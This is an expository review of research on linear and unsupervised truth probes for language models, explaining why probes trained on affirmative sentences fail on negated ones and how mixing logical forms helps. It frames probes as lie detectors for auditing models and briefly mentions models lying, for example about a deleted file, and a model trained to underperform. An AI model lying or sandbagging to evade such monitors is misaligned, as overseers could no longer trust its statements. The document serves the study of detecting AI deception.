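# Negation, conjunction and question form in the training of truth probes for language models

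## What a truth probe is and why the form of its training sentences matters

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Researchers usually train one on short, labeled factual claims, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Australia" (false). These probes often do well on facts they weren't trained on but fail when similar facts are stated with the word "not". Since 2023 researchers have been studying why this happens and how much it helps to add negated sentences, compound sentences and questions to the training data.

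Researchers are interested in probes because they distrust what models say. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that a model can confidently state falsehoods, and that a model asked what it believes need only give a reasonable-sounding answer. A reading of the model's internal state would not depend on that answer.

### From a sentence to a vector

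A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called an activation, for each token, using that token's current vector and the vectors of the tokens before it.

The main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. If "The city of Paris is in France." comes to eight tokens, counting the period, the model produces 256 vectors in reading it, one for each token at each layer. Together they contain a little over a million numbers, but a probe normally reads just one of the vectors.

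Most researchers take the vector from the last token, because information in these models flows only forward. The vector for the opening "The" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention France or Australia, so any representation of whether the whole claim is true has to be near the end. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked this by copying activations from a true sentence into a model's processing of a false one, position by position. The vectors over the last word and the period were among those that pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark preferred the period because vectors over the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself, so that sentences ending in "China" group together whether they are true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both positions and found little difference. Researchers also have to pick a layer, and that choice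 matters much more than early work assumed.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe is linear. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, one first averages all the training vectors to get a mean μ, then subtracts μ from each activation h, and then computes

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the sigmoid function σ maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w until p is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.

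Since w has as many entries as h, it also marks a direction in the space of activations, called the truth direction. Moving an activation along w raises p, and moving it at right angles to w leaves p unchanged. A linear probe cannot work out where Paris is, so if it succeeds, the model's activations already contain something that separates the true sentences from the false ones and that a weighted sum can detect. This may be a property other than truth.

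### Accuracy, AUROC and inverted separation

Accuracy is the share of statements a probe gets right when any p above 0.5 counts as "true". AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC) needs no cutoff. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the probe gets two of the four right at the 0.5 cutoff, which is no better than chance. But it ranks the true statement higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75.

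Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely on negated sentences. For example, the word "not" might shift every activation the same way, so that all negated statements score below the cutoff. Accuracy would then fall to 50%, but AUROC would stay at 1 as long as the true statements still scored above the false ones.

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance and 0 means complete inversion, in the wording of von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Both 0.5 and 0 are failures, but they are very different ones. At 0.5 the probe's ranking is no guide to which statements are true. At 0 the ranking is perfect and upside down: every true statement scores below every false one. Reverse the sign of w and an AUROC of 0.02 becomes 0.98. So the information is there, and the probe reads it with the wrong sign. The name for this is inverted separation.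 Levinstein and Herrmann have an analogy that fits, about a forecaster whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong about stock prices. By reversing the uncle's every call, the forecaster is always right. (Their own point is that these excellent forecasts are not the uncle's opinions, and that a probe's output likewise need not be the model's.)

Reversing a probe's scores on the sentences it gets backwards works only if we know which sentences those are. If a probe ranks affirmative sentences perfectly and negated ones perfectly backwards, its AUROC on an even mixture of the two can be 0.5, the same as chance. It is therefore better to score the two kinds separately. *Social Priors* (2026), which uses a truth direction to read what fine-tuned versions of a model represent as true, does this and reports an AUROC of 1.0 for each kind.

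### The logical forms

Logical form is the way a statement is built from simpler claims. Five forms are common in work on truth probes, and one fact about Paris can illustrate all of them.

| Logical form | True or correct | False or incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The city of Paris is in France. | The city of Paris is in Australia. |
| Negated | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | The city of Paris is not in France. |
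| Conjoined ("and") | It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and that the city of Dortmund is in Germany. | It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and that the city of Dortmund is in Greece. |
| Disjoined ("or") | It is the case either that the city of Paris is in France or that the city of Dortmund is in Greece. | It is the case either that the city of Paris is in Australia or that the city of Dortmund is in Greece. |
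| Question with answer | What country is Paris in? France | What country is Paris in? Australia |

A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. Statements with "and" or "or" are compound statements. The "or" is inclusive, so a statement with "or" is true if at least one of its parts is true.

If the two parts of a conjunction were each independently true half the time, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true, and a probe could reach 75% accuracy by always answering "false". Marks and Tegmark therefore make each part true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that half the conjunctions are true. For disjunctions they use 1 − 1/√2, about 0.29, which also makes half of them true.

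Questions fit this scheme less well. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) joins each question to an answer and reads the activations at the last token. Marks and Tegmark exclude such pairs because, they argue, "What country is Paris in? France" is not a statement and so has no truth value. The label on such a pair records whether the answer is correct. Yes/no questions paired with answers are closer to statements. "Is the city of Paris in France? No" denies that Paris is in France, so "no" has the same function as "not" in a negated sentence. Poulis and colleagues use a third variant, which keeps the statement whole and puts "Is the following correct?" in front of it.

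### Truth and association

The names "Paris" and "France" often appear together in text. A model trained on a great deal of text may well carry a signal of this association, whether or not a given sentence contains a "not". This report calls that signal the association feature. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe might pick up "close association" instead of truth. In their example of how the two differ, LLaMA-2-70B is given the opening "The city of Paris is not in" and rates "France" as the most likely country to come next, which would make the sentence false. Across their city sentences, the probability the model assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for affirmative sentences and −0.63 for negated ones.

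Crossing polarity with association gives four cells:

| | Names that belong together | Names that do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirmative** | Paris is in France: true | Paris is in Australia: false |
| **Negated** | Paris is not in France: false | Paris is not in Australia: true |

The labels "true" and "belongs together" are the same in the top row but opposite in the bottom row. Someone who trains a probe on the top row alone and gets a perfect score cannot tell from that score which of the two the probe has learned.

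Let truth be T = +1 or −1, association A = +1 or −1, and polarity P = +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. In the table, T = P × A. Suppose the model's activations carry both truth and association, and a probe's score is αT + βA. The score is then (α + β)T on affirmative sentences, where A = T, and (α − β)T on negated sentences, where A = −T. Training on affirmative sentences increases α + β but doesn't determine how much each weight contributes. If truth has the larger weight, the probe still separates true from false negated sentences, but by a smaller margin. If association has the larger weight, the probe scores false negated sentences above true ones. If the weights are equal, they cancel on negated sentences and AUROC drops to 0.5.

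Training only on negated sentences has the opposite defect. A probe can then succeed by learning "these names do not belong together", and it will get affirmative sentences backwards. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences requires α + β and α − β to both be positive, so the probe must give truth more weight than association. This is the basic argument for mixing forms, and experiments in late 2023 supported it.

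Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls the general problem "perfect aliasing". Two candidate labels agree on every training example, so the training data cannot show which one the probe's score measures. On any set of sentences where the two labels are opposites, the probe's AUROCs against them add up to exactly 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.02 for truth on negated sentences therefore has an AUROC of 0.98 for association.

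Jayabahu makes an observation about a different pair of labels that also applies to the table. A linear probe cannot separate true from false using association and polarity alone. Such a probe's score is uA + vP + c, where u and v are weights and c is a constant. Whatever their values, the scores of the two true cells add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two false cells, so the true cells cannot both be above zero while the false cells are both below it. If a linear probe does separate all four cells, the activations must contain something more than those two signals. Success on mixed data is therefore more informative than success on either row.

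Association is only one of the labels that a probe can learn instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list others, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". A probe that had learned the first would give every negated sentence a low score, so its AUROC on negated sentences would be near 0.5 instead of near 0. Similarly, a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to distinguish the ground instead of the animals.

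The remedy is a transfer test, in which researchers train the probe on one dataset or logical form and test it on another, chosen so that the candidate labels disagree. Levinstein and Herrmann ran such a test with negated sentences in 2023, and most of their probes did worse than chance.

Not every change of form is a good test of whether a probe relies on association between names. A true conjunction of two affirmative claims contains two pairs of names that belong together, and a false one contains one or none. A true disjunction contains one or two such pairs, and a false one contains none. A probe that only added up association would therefore rank true statements above false ones within each form, so a high AUROC on "and" or on "or" does not rule association out. Its errors would come only from the cutoff between true and false, because a conjunction with only one matching pair is false,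 while a disjunction with one is true.

### What is at stake for lie detection

Berger (2026) observes in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that many lie detectors for language models are truth probes applied to a model's own output. On the usual definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. People lie in both affirmative and negated sentences, and there is no reason to expect models to use only one form. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses the lies "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" to illustrate how linear probes fail when the wording changes from affirmative to negated. A detector that tracked only word association would pass "The sky is not blue" as true and flag the honest "The sky is not green". Denials are also among the sentences an auditor most wants to check. For example, if a model lies when asked about a file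 it deleted, it will probably use a negated sentence.

How reliable a truth probe needs to be depends on its use. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one auditing tool among many, even if it detects only something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that it can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%". They judge the strong hope well out of reach for current methods. For the weak hope, a correlation may be enough on affirmative sentences, but on negated sentences the correlation changes sign, so the probe would mislead an auditor even as one tool among many.

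Probes' results on actual lies vary widely with the test. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on politically motivated falsehoods, on every model except the smallest. On a model trained to underperform in mathematics, the AUROC was 0.63. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes respond to features that merely correlated with truth in their training data, such as whether an answer complies with an instruction. This is why *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also scores its lie-detection probes on kinds of lie absent from their training data, which is a form of transfer test. Even a probe that detected truth perfectly would miss some deception, because some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false, as Berger found.

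## 2022 to mid-2023: the first truth probes and their failure on the word "not"

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a truth probe without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The following April, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network as a truth probe, using statements labeled true or false. By the end of June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann had tested both methods on sentences containing "not" and found that neither worked.

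### A supervised probe trained on six topics

Azaria and Mitchell argue that a language model needs some internal signal of truth to predict what comes next. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" will probably be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a discussion of the other planets.

To look for such a signal, they compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled in sentences from tables. The row for hydrogen gives the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another row gives the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the last topic, they asked ChatGPT for well-known scientific facts and then for the opposite of each, and two people checked the results. Even these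 opposites don't always contain "not". ChatGPT made "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" false by changing "cloudy" to "clear". A false sentence from the tables pairs a name with a value that belongs to something else, so truth coincides with association in nearly all of this training data.

The probe has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a sigmoid output. Unlike a linear probe, it can draw curved boundaries between true and false, so it has no single truth direction. Azaria and Mitchell tested it on two 32-layer models, Meta's OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B, using activations from layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy peaked at 71% for OPT (layer 20) and 83% for LLaMA-2 (layer 16). Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave 54%. The same network trained on vectors from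 BERT, an older and smaller language model, also got 54%, so the wording of the sentences did not reveal which were true. On 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, the best layer reached 64%, or 71% after they adjusted the cutoff for calling a sentence true.

Testing on an unseen topic measures transfer between topics, but the logical form of the statements stays the same. The closest thing to a test of negation is a short list of extra statements with the probe's scores. Two of them are negated, "Humans don't need water" (0.03) and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" (0.08). The word "not" clearly affected the score, because "Jennifer Aniston is an actress" scored above 0.99. But both negated sentences are false, so a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would have looked just as good.

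### CCS: a probe trained without labels

CCS replaces labels with a fact about logic: a claim and its denial cannot both be true, and one of them must be. Burns and colleagues take a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions, and a linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties, called losses, as small as possible on average:

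consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimize it. The confidence loss penalizes that probe because it is 0.25 per question when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. A probe that always outputs 0 would minimize the confidence loss, but its consistency loss would be 1.

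The two versions of a question differ in their last word as well as in truth. A probe could therefore reach zero loss by giving 1 to everything ending in "Yes" and 0 to everything ending in "No", regardless of which answers were true. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalize the "Yes" and "No" versions separately before training. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation, so that the two sets no longer form separate clusters. A linear probe's weighted sum then has the same average over both sets in the training data, so it cannot score every "Yes" version above every "No" version.

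The losses also don't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". A probe that labels every statement incorrectly satisfies them as well as one that labels every statement correctly. Burns and colleagues score the probe both ways and keep the better result, so its accuracy cannot fall below 50%, and the score would not reveal that the probe was inverted on a whole test set. In an appendix, they suggest using compound statements to identify the "true" end. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The side where the probe puts the "and" statement is therefore the false side, provided that the model can handle "and".

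On ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. These averages cover five models and exclude a sixth, T0, which had already been trained on most of the datasets. Burns and colleagues also tested CCS with absurd question-and-answer pairs in front of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lie detector should stay accurate in this way, but correct answers in front of the prompt had much the same effect, so the prefix may simply have confused the model.

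The results were weaker on GPT-J, where CCS reached at most 62.1%. GPT-J was the only one of the six models built, like today's chatbots, to predict text from left to right. CCS relies on negation, but its negations were mostly a "No" or a "Negative" in the answer slot, so it was still unclear whether it would work on a plain sentence and the same sentence with "not".

### The supervised probe on negated sentences

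Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They read activations at layers 52, 56 and 60, trained ten probes for each dataset and layer, and kept the most accurate. They added a dataset of 10,000 sentences about capitals. On affirmative sentences about unseen topics, the probes did about as well as the originals. Their accuracy ranged from 0.69 on chemical elements at the worst layer to 0.97 on capitals, a dataset that overlaps with the one on cities.

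Then they negated statements from two of the datasets. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its label changed from true to false. They called the new sets NegFacts and NegCompanies. About half the sentences in each are true, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Test set | Negated sentences in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
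| Facts | none | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| NegFacts | none | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| NegFacts | NegCompanies | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | none | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| NegCompanies | none | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| NegCompanies | NegFacts | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

When the probes are trained only on affirmative sentences, five of the six results on negated sentences are worse than guessing. Shifting all the scores equally cannot explain this, since it would leave accuracy at 50% or above. A probe that falls below 50% must give some false sentences higher truth scores than some true ones.

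The probe only partly ignored "not". If it had ignored the word completely, every right answer on an affirmative sentence would have become a wrong answer on its negation, and an accuracy of 0.81 on the facts would have become roughly 0.19 on NegFacts. The actual figure at that layer was 0.373. The probes seem to have picked up a mixture of truth and association, in which association often, but not always, had the larger weight.

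Levinstein and Herrmann next trained new probes on both affirmative and negated sentences, one of the first attempts to mix logical forms in a truth probe's training data. For the test on NegFacts, they trained on all seven affirmative datasets, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. For the test on NegCompanies, they used the negated sentences from NegFacts instead. Every score rose above 0.5, but the best was 0.629, far below what the same kind of probe achieved on affirmative sentences. They concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth, though they granted that training on more negations and other combinations of sentences would likely produce better probes.

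This may have been too few negations to test whether training on them helps. The seven affirmative datasets hold about 16,000 sentences, so the 550 negations made up only about 3% of the training data, and a probe could get all of them wrong with little loss of training accuracy. Training on the affirmative versions of the test sentences may even have hurt. A flexible probe that had memorized "The earth orbits the sun" as true could easily give a high score to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", whose activation may be similar. Levinstein and Herrmann did not vary the share of negations, so their experiment doesn't show whether training on negations is ineffective in general or only in the proportion they used.

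### CCS on negated sentences

For CCS, Levinstein and Herrmann paired each affirmative sentence with its negation, so "not" marked the negative member of each pair, as "No" had for Burns and colleagues. The probes reached very low losses, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. The table gives the results for a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units.

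| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Mean output, affirmative | Mean output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.502 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.568 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.552 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

Since about half the sentences of each kind are true, a probe that tracked truth would average about 0.5 in both columns. At layers 56 and 60, the probe gave almost every affirmative sentence a score near 1 and almost every negated sentence a score near 0, because it had learned which sentence contained the negation. At layer 52, it satisfied the losses in some other way but was no more accurate.

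Normalization should have prevented this cheat. Levinstein and Herrmann subtracted the means and divided by the standard deviations, as Burns and colleagues had done. But two groups with matching averages may still differ in how the numbers in their vectors vary together, and a network with a hidden layer can exploit that difference. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of their paper for an online forum, they say that normalization failed only for these network probes. The linear probes were still no better at finding truth, with losses between 0.002 and 0.004 and accuracy between 53% and 56%.

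### Could any training data single out truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann think that better data would not be enough, and they give a separate argument against each method.

They object that researchers can train supervised probes only on statements they are able to label, which means clear and uncontroversial ones. For such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to check online, true and acceptable to say in company, or true and free of negation. A probe that had found any of these would pass the usual tests. Researchers can rule out some of these properties with better data, but on this argument they cannot rule out all of them and still label their sentences correctly.

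Their own results can be used to check one candidate, a probe for "true and contains no negation", which would have an accuracy of about 0.5 on NegFacts. The affirmative-trained probes scored around 0.4, so they must have been doing something else, at least in part. The argument is also weakest for negation, because anyone who can label "The earth orbits the sun" can label its negation with no extra work. Researchers can therefore produce as many statements as they like that are true but contain a negation. Testing for "true and commonly believed" is much harder, because it requires statements that most people get wrong but whose truth is beyond dispute. Such statements exist (botanists count bananas as berries), but there are not many thousands of them.

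The argument against CCS is more formal. For any statement x and any property P that a statement can have,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1,

because "not x or not P" is simply the denial of "x and P". Let x be "Bananas are berries" and let P be the property that most people believe x. The statement is true but not widely believed. Imagine a probe that scores an affirmative sentence by whether it is "true and commonly believed", and scores the negated sentence by whether the affirmative one is "false or not commonly believed". It gives "Bananas are berries" a 0 and "Bananas are not berries" a 1. The two scores add up to 1 and the probe is fully confident, so both losses are zero, and both answers are wrong.

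One could add further rules, for example that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that checking every axiom of probability would exclude some properties without coming close to isolating truth. This seems right, because a person's false beliefs can be perfectly consistent, and a probe that reproduced them would pass every test of coherence. The compound statements that Burns and colleagues propose can be used to distinguish a probe from the same probe with true and false swapped, but not to distinguish the truth from what a consistent but mistaken person believes.

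The equation doesn't show whether probes will find such properties in practice. Burns and colleagues had claimed only that few other features in a language model are likely to be consistent in the way that truth is. Logic alone can't refute this, because it is a claim about what models contain. The experiment was stronger evidence against it, because it found an actual feature, the presence of a negation, that satisfied the losses better than truth did.

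### Three replies to the experiment

Ambiguous sentences in the data may have lowered the probes' accuracy, but they cannot explain a score of 0.373. Levinstein and Herrmann note that one sentence in the facts dataset, "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", is not clearly true. Negation can make such sentences more ambiguous, because it is hard to say exactly when the sky would count as "not often cloudy" before rain. But random mistakes in the labels pull accuracy towards 0.5 from either side, so they could explain a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 but not a fall below 0.5. Marks and Tegmark tested the ambiguity explanation later in 2023 with cleaner datasets.

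**The layers were too late.** Levinstein and Herrmann chose layers near the end on the theory that a model assesses truth only after processing grammar and wording. A reader of the forum version objected that the last layers, like the first, seem to deal more with individual tokens, while the middle ones handle more abstract features. Another reported that the best probe in an 80-layer Llama model was at layer 22. Earlier results also favored layers nearer the middle. Azaria and Mitchell got their best averages at layers 20 and 16 of 32, and Burns and colleagues found that middle layers beat the last ones in two of their models. The table above hints at the same problem, since adding negations to the training data helped least at layer 60.

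Poulis and colleagues tested the effect of layers directly in 2026. Their probes, trained on simple affirmative sentences, ranked negated sentences almost perfectly backwards at layers 4 to 10 but did well on them by the middle of the network. So whether a probe fails on negation can depend on the layer. But these probes failed early in the network, while Levinstein and Herrmann's failed at the very end, so the reply is plausible but unproven for LLaMA 30b.

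One possible explanation for the failure is that the model was too weak. Burns and colleagues note that CCS can work only if the model is able to judge whether the input is true and actually does so. The same is true of any probe, and LLaMA 30b may not have met this condition for sentences with "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested the hypothesis that the failure depends more on the model than on the probe, using models of increasing capability from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B.

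However, a model's bad answers are poor evidence for this reply. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared probes with answers in base models, which have had no training as assistants. In two of them, OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly. OLMo 2's answers reflected this distinction only weakly, and Apertus's answers ranked the statements the wrong way round. A model can thus handle "not" badly in what it writes even when its activations encode whether the statement is true. Blaming LLaMA 30b for the failure would require showing that its activations lacked this information, and a probe's failure to find it is not enough to show that.

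### What became of CCS and negation

Later work on CCS examined features that compete with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that CCS can pick up spurious cues. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traced the problem to normalization. Subtracting the two averages removes the most prominent difference between the halves of a pair, their wording. CCS then treats the next most prominent difference as the model's knowledge, but it may be something else.

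Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, returned to the word "not". Their method, polarity-aware CCS (PA-CCS), trains an ordinary linear CCS probe with "Yes" and "No" endings and then measures how it behaves when a sentence changes polarity. Their stated aim is to evaluate probes, not to improve them. Their sentences come in pairs, one harmful and one safe, such as a demeaning claim about a group and the same claim with "not". In the dataset built entirely from such negations, "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful sentences and 47.5% of the safe ones, so the word alone is almost no help in telling them apart. This removes the shortcut that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had used.

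Each pair yields four scores: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe sentence followed by "Yes" and by "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. From these Sadiekh and colleagues compute two measures:

contradiction index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

polar consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both sentences or rejects both. Scores of 0.85 and 0.88 give an index of about 0.77, while scores of 0.92 and 0.14 give about 0.20 (taking each "No" score as 1 minus the "Yes" score). Polar consistency compares the probe's score for agreeing with one sentence to its score for rejecting the other. It is near zero when the two match and negative when the probe's preference for one sentence flips with the ending. It is also zero for a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, so it means little without the contradiction index.

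Sadiekh and colleagues ran this on 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. The probe distinguished harmful from safe sentences with at least 75% accuracy at 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, and at 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while switching to a dataset that also included rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. So in larger models the probes were responding to "not" as a word with a meaning. This fits the view that LLaMA 30b's successors handle negation better, although the labels here mark harm, not truth.

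Even so, the separation was modest. At the layers of the larger models where accuracy reached 75%, the median contradiction index was 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a probe that answered 0.5 to every sentence.

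## Late 2023: training on statements together with their opposites

Negated sentences made up only about 3% of the mixed training data that Levinstein and Herrmann used. In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on equal numbers of statements and their negations. They used LLaMA-13B at first, then LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in a 2024 revision. Including the negations helped, but mostly on other sentences with "not". Pairing "larger than" statements with "smaller than" statements improved transfer more widely, but the resulting direction had less influence on the model's answers.

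### Datasets built in pairs

Marks and Tegmark's predecessors had used some confusing sentences, so Marks and Tegmark wrote new ones that are simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial. (Mostly, at least. One of their sample true statements is that Sevastopol is in Ukraine, which Russia disputes.)

| Dataset | Example or template | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) | 1,496 |
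| neg_cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. (true) | 1,496 |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. (false) | 354 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. (true) | 354 |
| larger_than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. (true) | 1,980 |
| smaller_than | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four. (false) | 1,980 |
| cities_cities_conj | It is the case both that … and that … | 1,500 |
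| cities_cities_disj | It is the case either that … or that … | 1,500 |

Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. Each country appears about as often in false sentences as in true ones, because otherwise a sentence ending in "China" would be true more often than false. The number sets use the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten. Each set contains all 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, so exactly half of the comparisons are true.

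Replacing "larger" with "smaller" in the number sets reverses the truth of a comparison without adding "not". These sets therefore test whether probes fail specifically on the word "not" or on any rewording that turns a true statement into a false one.

In LLaMA-13B, probes trained only on cities generalized poorly to neg_cities, and probes trained only on larger_than generalized poorly to smaller_than. This weakens two possible explanations for Levinstein and Herrmann's result. Ambiguous sentences cannot be the whole explanation, because these sentences are very clear. The choice of very late layers cannot be the whole explanation either, because Marks and Tegmark read the activations at layer 12 of 40.

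### What text probability can explain

The paired sets also help to separate truth from text probability. Given the correlations reported earlier, 0.85 on cities and −0.63 on neg_cities, a probe that measured only text probability would tend to rank the city sentences correctly and their negations backwards. A probe that classifies both sets well therefore cannot be measuring probability alone. Probability is nearly useless as a guide to truth on the number comparisons. For example, LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to the false sentence "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true sentence "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

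As a further check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 passages that make no factual claim. Each passage ends in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. These probes beat chance on cities but did poorly overall, especially on the negated sets.

None of this excludes a probe that combines truth with probability, provided that truth has the larger weight.

### Two features, one of which reverses

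Marks and Tegmark used principal component analysis to see how the model arranges true and false statements. This method finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In LLaMA-13B, true and false city sentences separated along one axis. The negated sentences separated just as clearly, but along an axis roughly perpendicular to the first. For larger_than and smaller_than, the two axes pointed in almost opposite directions.

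They considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only features such as the size of numbers or the association between a city and its country, each of which happens to match truth on some datasets. It might have a separate truth feature for each kind of statement, such as one for affirmative sentences and another for negated ones. Or it might have a single truth feature alongside other features whose correlation with truth changes from one dataset to the next. They favored this last explanation, which they call "misalignment from correlational inconsistency". For the city sentences, the inconsistent feature would be the association between city and country.

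The change from layer to layer fits this account. In LLaMA-13B, the axes for cities and neg_cities pointed in opposite directions at layer 8 and were at right angles by layer 10. In LLaMA-2-13B, they kept rotating until they aligned. (Measurements from 2026 follow this change through many more layers.) Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers compute something like "close association", and that a more abstract feature, which matches truth in both sets, becomes more prominent in later layers. They describe a similar progression with model size, in which small models represent surface features of the text and large ones more abstract properties.

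One truth feature plus association would produce right angles, and so would two separate truth features, so right angles alone don't distinguish the two accounts. Opposite axes are more informative. If affirmative and negated sentences had unrelated truth features, a probe trained on one kind would score about chance on the other, not below it. Levinstein and Herrmann's accuracy of 0.373 on negated facts, like the opposite axes at layer 8, suggests a feature that reverses between the two kinds of sentence.

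### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark also introduced a very simple probe. The mass-mean probe needs no optimization. One averages the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺ and those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and takes the difference as the truth direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe then scores a new activation x as σ(θ · x), after subtracting the mean of the dataset from x.

The usual alternative, logistic regression, fits the weights that best predict the labels, but these may not point along the feature of interest. Suppose truth lies along one direction, and an irrelevant feature that varies independently of truth lies along another, not perpendicular to the first. Changes in the irrelevant feature then add noise to any score taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression reduces this noise by tilting its weights away from the irrelevant feature, and therefore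 away from the truth direction. The mean difference does not tilt, because the irrelevant feature has the same average among true and false statements and cancels in the subtraction.

Tilting the probe's direction helps on data like the training data. For such data, Marks and Tegmark use a second version of the probe, σ(θ · Σ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after centering the true and false groups separately. They prove that if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ. For other datasets they use the plain mean difference, θ, which generalizes better.

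Taking the mean difference cancels only features that are unrelated to truth in the training data. In affirmative sentences about cities, association is almost the same as truth, so the mean difference includes all of it.

### How the share of negated sentences affects the probe

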